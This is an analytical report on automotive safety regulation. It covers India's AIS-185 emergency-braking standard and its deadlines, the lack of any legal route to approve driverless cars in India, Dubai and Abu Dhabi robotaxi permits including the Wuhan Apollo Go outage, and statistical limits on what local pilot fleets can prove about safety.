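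The Ministry of Road Transport and Highways issued a final rule on 11 November 2025 and corrected it ten days later. Its *Corrigendum* (2025) makes emergency braking and a stability function compulsory from 1 January 2027 for new models and from 1 October 2027 for all models. VahanBazaar's *Truck Safety Kit Rule* (2026), a guide from a used-vehicle website, says the four warning systems become compulsory in October 2027 for new models and January 2028 for all models, but notes that published summaries differ on some of the dates for new models. Autocar Professional's *Government Mandates Advanced Safety Systems for Heavy Commercial Vehicles* (2026) reports that the road transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, told parliament in February 2026 that the phase-in would begin in October 2027.

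The dates for all models have slipped by 12 to 15 months. These rules are final, unlike the cybersecurity ones, but the braking and warning requirements hadn't taken effect as of early December 2026. They apply only to newly built vehicles, so trucks already on the road don't need the equipment.

The proposed deadlines for cars are later. A draft published on 22 October 2026 would require emergency braking on new car models from October 2030 and on all models still in production from October 2032, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt proposes mandatory automatic emergency braking in new car models* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Proposes 2030 AEBS Rule for New M1 Passenger Vehicles* (2026) reports that from October 2028, any car or light goods vehicle that has emergency braking would have to meet the Indian standard, AIS-185. The ministry allowed 30 days for comments and gave no date for a final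 decision.

The 2028 step exists because manufacturers already sell cars with these systems in India. Until it takes effect, a manufacturer can sell a car that brakes by itself without showing an Indian agency that the function meets AIS-185, even though India has both the standard and agencies to apply it.

Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory emergency braking for all cars from October 2032* (2026) reports that the same draft would make automatic steering functions and emergency lane keeping compulsory in October 2029 for passenger vehicles registered as transport vehicles, mainly taxis. The government wants to halve road deaths by 2030, but emergency braking would become compulsory on new car models only in October of that year, too late to contribute much.

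### Emergency braking: the Indian text and its source

ARAI's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System (AEBS)* (2025) is the text of AIS-185. It cites the original series of UN Regulation No. 152, with its fifth supplement, as its source.

In the main test, a car drives straight at a stationary car or a soft replica of one. Measurement begins at least four seconds before the expected collision, when the car is about 67 metres away at 60 km/h. The driver may make slight steering corrections but does nothing else. The car must avoid the target when travelling at 40 km/h or less, but at 60 km/h it may hit the target at no more than 35 km/h.

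The pedestrian test uses a child-sized dummy crossing at 5 km/h. A car travelling at up to 30 km/h must avoid the dummy, but one that starts at 60 km/h may hit it at up to 45 km/h. The agency runs each scenario twice and may allow one repeat if a run fails. No more than a tenth of all runs may fail.

| Part of AIS-185 | Content | Relation to UN Regulation No. 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 4 | Electromagnetic compatibility, brakes and anti-lock function | Indian standards replace the UN regulations cited |
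| Clause 5 | Driver override, switching off, warnings | Copied, with new numbering |
| Clause 6 | Tests against another car | Speeds and limits copied |
| Clause 7 | Tests against a child pedestrian | Speeds and limits copied |
| Clause 8 | Cyclists | "Reserved"; later UN versions include a cyclist test |
| Annex 1 | Audit of the safety concept and simulated faults | Copied, with the test agency in charge |
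| Annex 1, Appendix 2 | Situations in which the car should not brake | Copied, with diagrams for left-hand traffic |

The copying is sometimes careless. A clause on switching the system off refers to "paragraph 5.4.1 above", which covers the subject in the UN regulation, but AIS-185 has no such paragraph. Other passages are harmless but out of place in India. One clause allows emergency braking to adapt while an automated lane-keeping system is driving, and another requires manufacturers to explain how the system copes with packed ice.

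The standard changes little for Indian conditions beyond citing Indian reference standards and accounting for traffic on the left. It includes no test with a motorcycle, an auto-rickshaw or a cow, although riders of two-wheelers are the largest group killed on Indian roads. The speed targets for pedestrian tests apply only in daylight, on a flat, dry road, with one person crossing at a right angle. The standard excludes situations with several pedestrians because it treats them as ambiguous, although they are normal on a busy Indian street. Outside the listed conditions, the system has no speed target to meet, but it mustn't switch itself off or change its behaviour unreasonably.

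Passing AIS-185 therefore shows much the same things about a car as passing the original version of the UN regulation. The Indian certificate also shows that an Indian agency witnessed the tests, but it adds hardly any evidence about how the car copes with Indian traffic.

### Local fit, testing capacity and cost

India can adapt UN vehicle rules to its own roads but has barely done so. The committee could add a motorcycle test next year, and the ministry could require every carmaker to pass it before sale, even for cars that already have a UN approval. AIS-185 so far gives little support to the usual argument for national standards, that foreign rules don't suit local roads.

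The better argument is that examining vehicles builds expertise that a country does not gain by only accepting certificates. Under AIS-185, the agency inspects the manufacturer's hazard analysis, decides which hazards to question and can choose test speeds within the standard's range. Under AIS-189, it would receive yearly reports directly from the manufacturer.

*Automotive Cybersecurity*, a paper from the engineering body SAE, notes that both manufacturers and test agencies need to acquire the skills and tools for AIS-189 and AIS-190. Incident data from vehicles are also lacking. The Ministry of Road Transport and Highways' list of texts in preparation, *Automotive Industry Standards (AIS)*, includes a draft on event data recorders. The draft's title begins with the UN's standard phrase "uniform provisions concerning the approval".

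The most obvious drawback is delay. ARAI's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System (AEBS)* (2022), an early draft of AIS-185, dates from June 2022. The final standard came more than three years later, and the requirement wouldn't cover every new car until October 2032. For trucks and buses, ARAI's *Type Approval of Motor Vehicles of categories M2, M3, N2 and N3* (2022) went out for comment in March 2022, and the requirement will reach all models in October 2027. The European Union published its text of the corresponding UN rule, UNECE's *Regulation No 131* (2014), in July 2014.

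Rewriting explains only part of the delay. Australia also puts UN requirements into national standards, and the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/01* (2021), on emergency braking for cars and light goods vehicles, appeared almost four years before AIS-185. Of India's ten years for cars, writing the standard took about three. The other seven are the wait for a rule and the time the ministry proposes to give industry. India could shorten that period without giving up its own standards. Cybersecurity also has a long delay after the standard, with two years between AIS-189 and the draft rule and another three before the last deadline.

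Manufacturers also pay for repeated tests. Business Standard's *Carmakers may get more design freedom with easing of technical requirements* (2026) cites a 2019 Indo-German study that put indicative vehicle-level testing charges for a passenger car at ₹80.2 lakh, or about ₹8 million. The burden falls mainly on models that sell in small numbers. The charges come to about ₹80 per car when spread over 100,000 cars, but about ₹40,000 per car for an importer selling 200, before the cost of engineers' time or delayed sales. The study predates these software standards. In its summary, *MoRTH Proposes Mandatory Cybersecurity Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Fox Mandal expects further spending on secure electronics, software validation and long-term support.

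Business Standard's sources say the ministry may drop the technical requirements for wheel-hub assemblies, brake fluid, ground clearance and accelerator controls, as the carmakers' association proposed. In return, manufacturers would have to ensure quality themselves and recall vehicles if parts failed on the road. The association also asked for relief on six other items, including brake hoses and wheel rims, but the ministry is unlikely to agree.

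The saving would be small, since the study's indicative charges for the four items total about ₹1.62 lakh, or 2% of the vehicle-level figure. For these parts, India would be moving towards self-certification, with recalls as the main safeguard. That risk is reasonable for ground clearance, which is easy to measure, but less so for brake fluid. The parts suppliers' association welcomed the plan but said manufacturers should still have to document some critical information about brake fluid.

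## India: driverless cars with no route to approval

An Indian test agency can approve a car's emergency braking under AIS-185, but a company with a driverless car has no standard to meet and nowhere to apply. Nitin Gadkari, the road transport minister, has said more than once that he won't allow driverless cars, though no Indian statute, rule or order appears to forbid them. The relevant Act was written for human drivers, but draft rules from Gadkari's own department set cybersecurity deadlines for vehicles at Level 3 and above.

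### An Act written for human drivers

*The Motor Vehicles Act, 1988* (India Code, 1988) never fully defines "driver". It specifies only that the word includes a person steering a vehicle under tow. But a driving licence authorises "the person specified therein" to drive, so software can't hold one. When Parliament amended the definitions in 2019, it added an entry for driver refresher courses but left the entry for "driver" unchanged, according to the later version on Indian Kanoon.

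Rules written without automation in mind also cause problems. *Section 126 of The Motor Vehicles Act, 1988* (lawx.in) bars a person driving or in charge of a vehicle from letting it stand in a public place with the driver's seat empty, unless the mechanism is off and the vehicle can't move by accident. A robotaxi waiting at a red light would probably break this rule, but it's less clear who would have committed the offence. A remote supervisor might count as being "in charge", or there might be no offender at all. Negligent driving can bring up to six months in prison, according to PRS India, but a prosecutor would first have to decide who was driving.

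The Act's definition of a motor vehicle excludes vehicles that run on fixed rails and those of a special type adapted for use only in a factory or other enclosed premises. A driverless cart built for a warehouse therefore needs no approval from the road ministry.

On public roads, developers treat the lack of rules as a prohibition. Gagandeep Reehal, co-founder of the Bengaluru start-up Minus Zero, told Chopra and Dhar in about 2022 that the company could do only limited testing on public roads because, without self-driving regulations, "we are not legally allowed to do that" (*Our Vision Is To Build A More Affordable And Safer Future*). He called it a chicken-and-egg problem, since India had no rules because it had no self-driving cars. Little had changed by November 2025, when P. Rajalakshmi, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Hyderabad, said at a road safety event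 that India had no explicit law or standard procedures for deploying and operating autonomous vehicles (Rediff Money, *Autonomous Vehicles: Regulatory Framework Needed*, 2025).

### The exemption for innovation

The government may not need a new Act to allow trials. Section 2B of the Motor Vehicles Act, in force since 1 September 2019, lets the central government exempt "certain types of mechanically propelled vehicles" from the Act to promote innovation, research and development (lawx.in, *Section 2B of The Motor Vehicles Act, 1988*). The power is very broad because it applies "notwithstanding anything contained in this Act". On its face, the government could use it to let a particular type of driverless shuttle run in one district of Bengaluru.

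The exemption is subject to any conditions the government prescribes, which under the Act means conditions set out in rules. These conditions would matter a great deal because the Act also contains the system of compulsory insurance and compensation for crash victims, and a blanket exemption could remove that protection along with the obstacles to driverless cars. Section 2B allows exemptions only from this Act, so criminal law would still apply. The section doesn't specify what evidence of safety an applicant should provide or who should judge it.

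It's unclear whether the government has ever used section 2B, for driverless vehicles or any others. Reehal and Rajalakshmi both spoke after the section came into force, and neither described a working procedure for getting permission. If the government has granted exemptions, they don't seem to have given developers a reliable route to approval.

### The minister's refusal

Gadkari's objection is about jobs. "I will never allow driverless vehicles in India," he told a reporter at an industry event in December 2023, adding that many drivers would lose their work (Murali, *Government will never allow driverless cars in India, Gadkari says*, 2023). He had taken the same position years earlier, apparently in 2017, when he accused taxi apps of making money from Indian drivers' skills and said the government wouldn't let them replace those drivers with machines (Autocar India, *Nitin Gadkari states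 no autonomous vehicles for India*).

Gadkari's remark to a reporter has no legal force, but his ministry writes the vehicle rules, and nobody can get a driverless car approved until it writes rules for them. He can therefore block approval without a ban. The refusal is also hard to challenge because there is no written decision with reasons that a developer could answer. Developers could try to answer a safety objection with crash data, but that data wouldn't address an objection about employment.

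The ministry's draft cybersecurity rules don't permit driverless cars, though they seem to conflict with Gadkari's "never". A driverless car that fully met AIS-189 would still have no driving standard to meet. Rajalakshmi described a national target of Level 3 and 4 vehicles in specific urban areas and on controlled routes by 2040, which is also hard to reconcile with "never". Gadkari may expect a successor to deal with that target.

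### Where Indian developers test

Rajalakshmi works at the Technology Innovation Hub on Autonomous Navigation (TiHAN), which the science ministry set up at IIT Hyderabad with ₹1.3 billion of public money. The Department of Science and Technology's *First of its kind testbed for autonomous navigation* describes a site with signal-controlled junctions, overpasses, dummy pedestrians and motorcyclists, simulators, and an airstrip for drones. Officials compared it to proving grounds in Britain, Singapore and South Korea, and expected its operating procedures to help the government write regulations.

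TiHAN also runs a driverless vehicle on ordinary campus roads. By August 2025 it had operated for a year and a half and carried more than 10,000 passengers without an accident, according to The Week's *IIT-H team comes up with tech for driverless vehicles* (2025). A driver rides along to watch for faults but isn't meant to intervene. The vehicle doesn't use public roads, and the team considers airports, warehouses and large campuses suitable for it. Because the institute controls the campus, it probably needed nobody else's permission. The record is encouraging, but campus traffic is much easier and less varied than traffic on a market street or a highway at night.

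Minus Zero began with plans for driverless taxis. It tested a three-wheeler with nobody in the driver's seat and an engineer in the back with a laptop and a wire to the brakes. It did most of its testing on open ground and private campuses. Reehal planned to start with fleets on private sites and then move to public roads in Singapore, because Singapore had rules for autonomous vehicles and India didn't. The company showed a Level 4 prototype in 2023 and later agreed with the truck maker Ashok Leyland to develop driverless trucks for ports and factories, according to The Core's *Self-Driving Cars*.

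Minus Zero has since turned to driver-assistance software, which still requires a driver, and was offering it to Ashok Leyland and Tata Motors. Mint attributes the change to the government's announcement that India would not move towards driverless cars, which left the company without a home market. It's unclear what became of the Singapore plan.

Swaayatt Robots, founded in Bhopal in 2015, has been bolder about using public roads. Its videos show an SUV steering itself past a cow, pedestrians and motorcycles on crowded streets in Madhya Pradesh. It is unclear who, if anyone, gave permission. Having a licensed person at the wheel would remove much of the legal difficulty, since the Act has no rule about how much of the driving that person must do. Entrepreneur India's *Swaayatt Robots Gains USD 4 Mn* reports that the company had given more than 80 demonstrations but had yet to show full autonomy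 on public roads.

Swaayatt is developing its technology for markets outside India. Its founder, Sanjeev Sharma, told The Core that the company uses Indian roads to validate a system it hopes to license to carmakers worldwide. Neither Swaayatt nor Minus Zero appears to have won approval for a driverless car abroad yet, but people in Madhya Pradesh already bear some of the risk of testing a system meant for customers elsewhere. Because India has no permit system for these tests, no authority has a duty to collect the results.

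Other developers keep their vehicles off the road. Ati Motors sells driverless cargo vehicles for warehouses and factories, as Open's *India's First Vision-Only Autonomous Car Was Built for Chaos* notes. In November 2026 the state government of Telangana was exploring a 35-kilometre network of driverless pods in Hyderabad, on elevated tracks with 64 stations, according to Sakshi Post's *Hyderabad Plans 35-km Driverless Elevated Podcar Network with 64 Stations* (2026). Suzuki and the American company Glydways agreed in July to study a similar idea for Ahmedabad, RideApart's *It Sure Looks Like Suzuki Might Help Bring American Robocars To India* reports. A separate track removes most of the safety problem because it has no cows or motorcycles on it. The employment problem remains, since pods may take passengers from taxi and auto-rickshaw drivers, yet cities can plan these systems while driverless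 taxis are still out of the question.

### Free spectrum for radar and talking cars

In June 2026 the government removed the licence requirement for car radar in the 77–81 GHz band and for vehicle communication in the 5.9 GHz band. Carmakers can now fit the same hardware they use in the United States and Europe, where the bands were already available, instead of paying for special Indian versions. Republic World reported the change under the headline *Government's Latest Policy Change Clears Way for Self-Driving Cars in India*. If the headline is right, the communications ministry, which handles radio licensing, has cleared the way for cars that the road ministry refuses to allow.

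I think the conflict is smaller than it looks. Emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings also use radar, and the road ministry supports all three. Autocar India's *India clears path for self-driving and vehicle safety technology* points out that the notices don't require anyone to use the technology. They lower the cost of building a driverless car without making it easier to register.

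In August the road ministry proposed that, from October 2028, every new two-wheeler, car and commercial vehicle carry a unit that uses the freed band to exchange data with nearby vehicles, according to Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028*. Another Indian standard, AIS-230, would set the requirements. The Week's *Forget E20, Gadkari now wants cars that talk to each other* (2026) describes a phased start in 2027. The units would warn a driver about a vehicle braking around a blind bend, which cameras and radar can't detect. The science ministry's spending on TiHAN is a much clearer case of one part of government funding what another won't allow.

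### Jobs against road deaths

The employment argument is serious. PRS India estimates, based on a 2022–23 survey, that about 15 million people, or 3% of the workforce, drive two-, three- and four-wheelers commercially. Truck and bus drivers add another 1%, which would be roughly 5 million people. Few countries have so many workers in a job that a machine might take over, and many of these drivers would struggle to find other work that pays as well.

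But the figure covers far more jobs than driverless taxis could threaten soon. It includes motorcycle couriers and auto-rickshaw drivers, whose vehicles no company is close to automating at scale. The Core also notes that drivers in India are plentiful and cheap, so taxi companies have little reason to buy expensive driverless cars. Long-distance trucking looks more exposed, because the routes are predictable and a machine needs no rest. When Gadkari spoke in 2017, his ministry's figures showed a shortage of 2.2 million drivers.

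A cap on driverless cars would protect most driving jobs while still allowing tests. The EU caps approvals at 1,500 vehicles a year for a single vehicle type. If India allowed the same number of driverless taxis, and each did the work of three drivers on shifts, they would displace 4,500 drivers, or 0.03% of the 15 million. Local permits like those the United Arab Emirates issues could keep the number lower still.

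Critics of the refusal, including Autocar India, argue that driverless cars could reduce road deaths because human error causes most crashes. India recorded more than 177,000 road deaths in 2024, in nearly half a million accidents. That is about 480 deaths a day, compared with at least 410 a day in 2016, when the government was promising to halve the toll within a few years.

Nobody knows whether driverless cars would be safer than human drivers on Indian roads. The usual figure, that human error was the critical reason in 94% of crashes, comes from American data for 2005 to 2007. The best evidence from driverless cars is also American. Waymo reported 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 22 million miles up to June 2024. By June 2026 it had covered more than 270 million miles with 82% fewer injury crashes, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*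 (2026). This is strong evidence about Waymo's cars in American cities, but it compares them only with American drivers and doesn't show how they would cope with unmarked lanes, cattle and wrong-way motorcycles.

I don't think India's refusal to allow driverless cars is causing many deaths at present, because even if a few thousand driverless taxis never hurt anyone, the national total would hardly change. Crash data do give some reason for hope, since speeding played a part in 73% of accidents in 2022, according to PRS India, and a driverless car can be made to keep to the limit. But it can't stop other vehicles from speeding. A speed limiter can also keep a human driver to the limit, at much lower cost and with no loss of jobs. The slow timetable for emergency braking probably matters more than the refusal of driverless cars.

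The safety benefit of driverless cars would also be difficult to measure. Police recorded 461,312 road accidents and 168,491 deaths in 2022, more than one death for every three accidents, which suggests that many minor crashes go unrecorded. There is therefore no reliable count of human drivers' minor crashes to compare with a test fleet's.

The greater harm from the refusal is lost experience. Trials with a few dozen cars would give ARAI and ICAT practice in judging driverless cars, and evidence about Indian traffic that no foreign authority can supply. If India wants Level 4 vehicles by 2040, its inspectors may have to judge them without that practice or evidence, while the companies that have tested on Indian streets keep their data private.

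## The United Arab Emirates: imported robotaxis under local permits

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. They use Chinese driving systems, and passengers can book many of the taxis through the American app Uber. The United Arab Emirates is not a party to the UN's 1958 Agreement, so it has no duty to accept a foreign approval, even one under UN Regulation No. 185. Each emirate's transport authority decides which companies may run cars on which streets and expands that permission in stages.

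Dubai first planned to use American cars. *Driverless in Dubai*, by Williams and Bowring, describes an agreement that made Cruise, a General Motors company, the city's exclusive robotaxi provider until 2029. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, and Dubai turned to the Chinese companies Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai.

### Federal and emirate powers

The federal government has taken the power to regulate self-driving cars but has been slow to use it. Under Federal Decree-Law No. 14 of 2024, in force since 29 March 2025, the Cabinet is to decide how authorities inspect, register and license these vehicles, as the UAE Government explains on its official portal. The interior minister proposes the rules. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), the Cabinet had six months to issue the law's executive regulations, but as of August 2026 it had issued neither these nor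 its decision on self-driving vehicles.

Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Ras Al Khaimah have each set their own rules for self-driving cars. Dubai passed a law and put its Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) in charge. Abu Dhabi has no separate statute for self-driving cars, but its Integrated Transport Centre issues permits under the supervision of a council for autonomous systems. Ras Al Khaimah, a smaller emirate, passed a law in January 2026 that requires a car to switch to a safe mode when it can't continue driving itself.

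Federal bodies were involved in Abu Dhabi's first permits for driverless commercial service. The Integrated Transport Centre's *Abu Dhabi Becomes the First City in the Region to Begin Commercial* (2025) credits the Cabinet's regulatory laboratory and a testing committee chaired by the Ministry of Interior. Once the Cabinet issues its rules, every emirate's permits will have to comply with them.

### What Dubai asks for

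Dubai started with a 2019 resolution on test runs, which the Dubai Media Office's *RTA enacts legislation governing trial runs of autonomous vehicles* links to a target of making a quarter of all trips in the city self-driving by 2030. Law No. 9 of 2023 then covered ordinary operation. According to the Dubai Media Office's summary, *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law regulating operations of autonomous vehicles in Dubai*, the Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) chooses the roads and sets the speed limits. A car must pass the RTA's technical test and be able to read road signs.

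According to PwC's *Dubai Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Law and recent regulatory developments* (2026), the RTA must license a company's vehicle and separately permit its activity, such as a taxi service. The agency can therefore accept a car as roadworthy and still limit the size of the business.

The company that operates the cars must pay for any damage they cause and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dubai law promotes autonomous vehicle use on public roads*. This rule suits a government with few software experts, because an injured pedestrian gets compensation before anyone works out whether a sensor, a map or a line of code caused the crash. The fines are small for a company like Uber, which has committed $50 million to expanding driverless services in Dubai, according to The National's *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services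 across Dubai by 2027* (2026). They stop at 50,000 dirhams, about $13,600, so a company of that size would worry far more about losing its permit.

The RTA added detailed rules in November 2025. Gulf News' *RTA sets safety, licensing and operational standards for self-driving vehicles* lists the evidence an applicant needs:

- a certificate from the manufacturer confirming successful road trials in its home country or another jurisdiction
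- proof that the vehicle meets the relevant UAE or Gulf standards
- tests in Dubai showing that the vehicle is safe in the local climate, with the data shared with the RTA and any problems fixed

PwC concludes that foreign testing or certification isn't enough by itself. The foreign certificate comes from the manufacturer, so the RTA could license a car that no foreign regulator has examined. The process is closer to self-certification plus a local test than to reliance on another authority.

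Once licensed, the cars must stay within designated routes and zones, and the operator must regain control without delay if a car malfunctions. Passengers must have a way to reach the operator in an emergency, and children under 16 must travel with an adult. The operator must report technical faults to the RTA immediately and may not alter or delete its records without permission. The local agent that supplies and maintains the cars can't activate the driving system until the RTA approves, and must switch it off if public safety is at risk.

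PwC notes that no single text sets out how a company gets from its first trial to full commercial service, and it advises companies to work out the stages with the RTA. The RTA can therefore slow down a company it has doubts about or speed up one it likes, and the public can't easily tell what a company had to prove at each stage.

The authority with that discretion has a stake in the result. The RTA has to refuse unsafe cars while also making a quarter of Dubai's trips self-driving by 2030, and the official summary lists attracting investment among the law's aims. Stephan Appt, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, praised Dubai as a test bed with "much less red tape than what we see in Europe".

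### Apollo Go's route to paid service

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi company, has been through every stage in Dubai. It began testing in August 2025 with 50 cars, according to the trade site EVMagz. That September, the RTA announced that it had granted its first on-road trial permits to Apollo Go, WeRide and Pony.ai (Dubai Media Office, *RTA Grants First Autonomous Driving Test Permits to Baidu’s Apollo Go*). A photograph in *Dubai RTA grants first robotaxi trial permits to Baidu, WeRide, Pony.ai* shows a trial car on Jumeirah Beach Road with a safety driver at the wheel to take over if the system makes a mistake.

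The Dubai Media Office (2026) reported that in January 2026 Apollo Go received Dubai's first permit to test without a safety driver. Ahmed Hashem Bahrozyan, a senior RTA official, said the trial would "rigorously test safety, reliability, and customer experience" on designated open roads.

Less than three months later, on 30 March 2026, the RTA opened paid service in Umm Suqeim and Jumeirah, two districts near the beach, according to the Dubai Media Office's *RTA Launches Autonomous Taxi Services via Uber and Apollo Go*. The first phase provided for 100 taxis, shared between Apollo Go and WeRide. Dubai Taxi Company, the city's largest taxi operator, supports Apollo Go's cars locally. The announcement doesn't specify whether an employee still rode in them.

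By July a ride cost 5 dirhams (about $1.36), according to Al Bayan's *5 دراهم فقط رسوم رحلة التاكسي ذاتي القيادة في دبي* (2026). *Uber and Baidu start driverless taxi service in Dubai* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Apollo Go's cars became available on the Uber app in August, still in the same two districts. Uber plans to add driverless rides in Downtown Dubai and the financial centre by 2027. Apollo Go hopes to run up to 1,000 cars in the city if the RTA agrees.

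Abu Dhabi moved faster: Apollo Go and its local partner AutoGo–K2 started on Yas Island in mid-July 2025 and had approval to run without anyone in the car by the end of September. During those months the fleet covered a little over 100,000 kilometres, and the supervisor moved from the driver's seat to the passenger seat and then out of the car. In November the partnership received one of the emirate's first two permits for driverless commercial service. WeRide received the other, after driving more than 800,000 kilometres in Abu Dhabi.

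Removing the supervisor in steps is sensible because a person on board can prevent a mistake from becoming a crash. However, crash figures then omit the mistakes that the supervisor corrected. The best evidence from a supervised trial is how often the supervisor had to act and why, and neither authority's announcements include this information.

### Evidence from China and evidence from Dubai

The RTA's launch announcement credits "the operator's fleet" with more than 150 million kilometres of "safe driving" and over 10 million trips in several cities, although the service had two operators. Baidu reported a larger total in its results for the second quarter of 2026, with more than 350 million kilometres driven, of which more than 240 million were fully driverless, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

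Distance driven shows experience, but to judge safety the RTA would also need the number and severity of crashes and which software was driving at the time. It may have received this information privately, but the announcement includes none of it.

Dubai has also published little about its own tests. The launch announcement mentions trials on designated roads but gives no results. In August Bahrozyan released figures for the whole Dubai programme, reported in Al Bayan's *دبي تسرّع وتيرة التحول نحو التنقّل الذاتي* (2026). The robotaxis had driven more than 4 million kilometres and made 7,613 customer trips. Of 144 cars, 48 were in operation, and together they made about 50 trips a day.

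Going by these figures, the Dubai operation was mainly a test programme with a small taxi service. Each working car carried about one customer a day, while WeRide's cars in Abu Dhabi made up to 20 trips in a 12-hour shift. Even if the average trip in Dubai was 20 kilometres, a high estimate for two neighbouring districts, customers were on board for only about 4% of the distance driven. This is a cautious way to begin, but it has given the cars little practice at picking up and dropping off passengers, when people step into traffic and other drivers lose patience.

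The August figures show 97% customer satisfaction but don't include crashes, injuries or interventions. Passengers can judge whether a car brakes smoothly, but not whether it would kill someone once in ten million kilometres or once in a billion.

Abu Dhabi's live monitoring is more useful. Its transport centre tracks the cars on a digital platform that logs incidents and violations as they happen, so it doesn't have to wait for companies to report their own failures. An official who has never read a safety case can see that cars keep stopping at the same junction. In July 2026 the emirate also introduced special number plates for experimental and commercial self-driving vehicles, which should help the police and the public identify them (LexisNexis, 2026).

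### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, the day after the RTA announced paid service in Dubai, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, the company's largest driverless service area in China. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100 and describes several rear-end collisions on the city's ring roads. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

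According to the column, the cars stopped because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers. They performed what engineers call a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which here meant stopping where they were. Stopping in place is reasonable for one car on a quiet street but dangerous for a hundred cars on fast roads. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The emergency button and the car's telephone brought no effective help, and traffic police had to get people out.

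Baidu suspended the Wuhan service on 1 April. China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months, until July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). A draft national standard completed in June would require cars to handle a lost connection using only their own systems. By 3 August, passengers could again call Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A month later, Baidu still hadn't published the specific cause or what it had changed, FintecDaily reported.

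Dubai Taxi Company and Apollo Go announced their commercial launch in Dubai on 2 April, a day after Baidu took its Wuhan fleet off the road. Dubai kept expanding access to the service that summer, and the RTA didn't mention Wuhan in its August statement. The RTA may have questioned Baidu privately and received a good answer, for instance that the Dubai cars used separate servers. Dubai's few dozen cars, in two districts, could also cause much less disruption than Wuhan's fleet.

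Still, Dubai's rules require an operator to regain control quickly and answer passengers in an emergency. Apollo Go had now seriously failed to do both at home, where it had built the record that supported its application. Published summaries of the rules list a duty to report technical faults, but they don't make clear whether this covers faults abroad. A city that accepts kilometres driven abroad as evidence should also ask operators to report failures there, and make continued operation depend on an explanation.

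### How much a local pilot can prove

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and a small fleet can prove almost nothing about them. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre. The chance of seeing none in $n$ kilometres is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

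$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If nobody died in Dubai's 4 million kilometres, the true rate could still be as high as 75 fatal crashes per 100 million kilometres. If nobody died in Yas Island's 100,000 kilometres, it could be as high as 3,000. To show a rate below one per 100 million kilometres, a fleet must drive 300 million kilometres without a death. If each car drives 300 kilometres a day, the time this takes depends only on the size of the fleet.

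| Fleet | Time to drive 300 million km |
|---|---|
| 48 cars (operating in Dubai in August 2026) | 57 years |
| 144 cars (Dubai's whole fleet) | 19 years |
| 500 cars | 5.5 years |
| 1,000 cars (Apollo Go's plan for Dubai) | 2.7 years |

Even these figures are optimistic. A single fatal crash raises the requirement to about 474 million kilometres, and a car with half the target fatal crash rate would have a 22% chance of completing the first 300 million kilometres without one. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but the company will replace its software many times in five years, and strictly, each update that changes how the car drives restarts the count.

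The assumption that crashes are independent is also doubtful. In Wuhan, one fault stopped around a hundred cars on the same evening. A fleet could have an excellent safety record per kilometre until a bad update or a lost connection affects every car.

Pilots are much better at measuring common events. If something happens once every 50,000 kilometres, such as a minor collision or a wrong turn into a bus lane, 4 million kilometres will produce about 80 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 22%. Near-crashes and interventions by remote staff can show a trend within weeks. A pilot can also show whether the cameras work in dust and summer heat, though Apollo Go's driverless testing before the paid launch took place between January and March, when Dubai is mild.

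The RTA could test for some failures with hardly any driving. It could put ten cars on a closed road, cut their data connection and time how long the operator takes to move them and answer the passengers. This would take an afternoon, require no access to the software and directly test what went wrong in Wuhan.

Dubai could use foreign data to supplement the few kilometres robotaxis have driven there, but almost all its evidence about the death rate would then come from China. If Baidu's 240 million driverless kilometres included no fatal crash, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 1.25 per 100 million kilometres. Adding all of Dubai's driving would lower it only to 1.23.

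But this calculation applies to Dubai only if the cars and driving conditions there are similar to those in China. An older version of the software may have driven many of the Chinese kilometres, at lower speeds and among different drivers. If the same system were three times as likely to kill someone on Dubai's roads, the bound of 1.25 would become 3.75, and more driving in Wuhan could not establish the size of that multiplier.

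A local pilot can give a rough idea of how well a foreign safety record applies in Dubai. The RTA could ask Baidu for its near-crash rate in a Chinese city and compare it with the rate in Dubai, using the same software version and definitions. If near-crashes were three times as common in Dubai, the RTA would have reason to distrust the Chinese safety record. If the rates were similar, it would have reason to give the foreign data more weight, although deaths don't always rise and fall with near-crashes. Dubai already requires companies to share their local trial data, so the RTA still needs the foreign data in comparable form.

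### Zagreb and the EU limit

A Chinese driving system has also reached the European Union with local permission. According to Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, Pony.ai and the Croatian company Verne began carrying passengers in Zagreb with nobody in the driver's seat in September 2026, the first such service in Europe. The cars follow a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport, and passengers book through Uber.

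The stages resembled Dubai's, though in Dubai Apollo Go had permission to test without a driver before it charged for rides. Commercial rides began in April with trained operators on board. Uber bookings followed in August, still with a safety driver, and the operators left the driver's seat about five months after the service opened.

Croatia cleared the service under its own national rules, which EU type approval doesn't replace. A Croatian permission is valid only in Croatia. To run the same car in Slovenia, Verne would need separate approval from the Slovenian authorities, who have no duty to accept Croatia's judgement.

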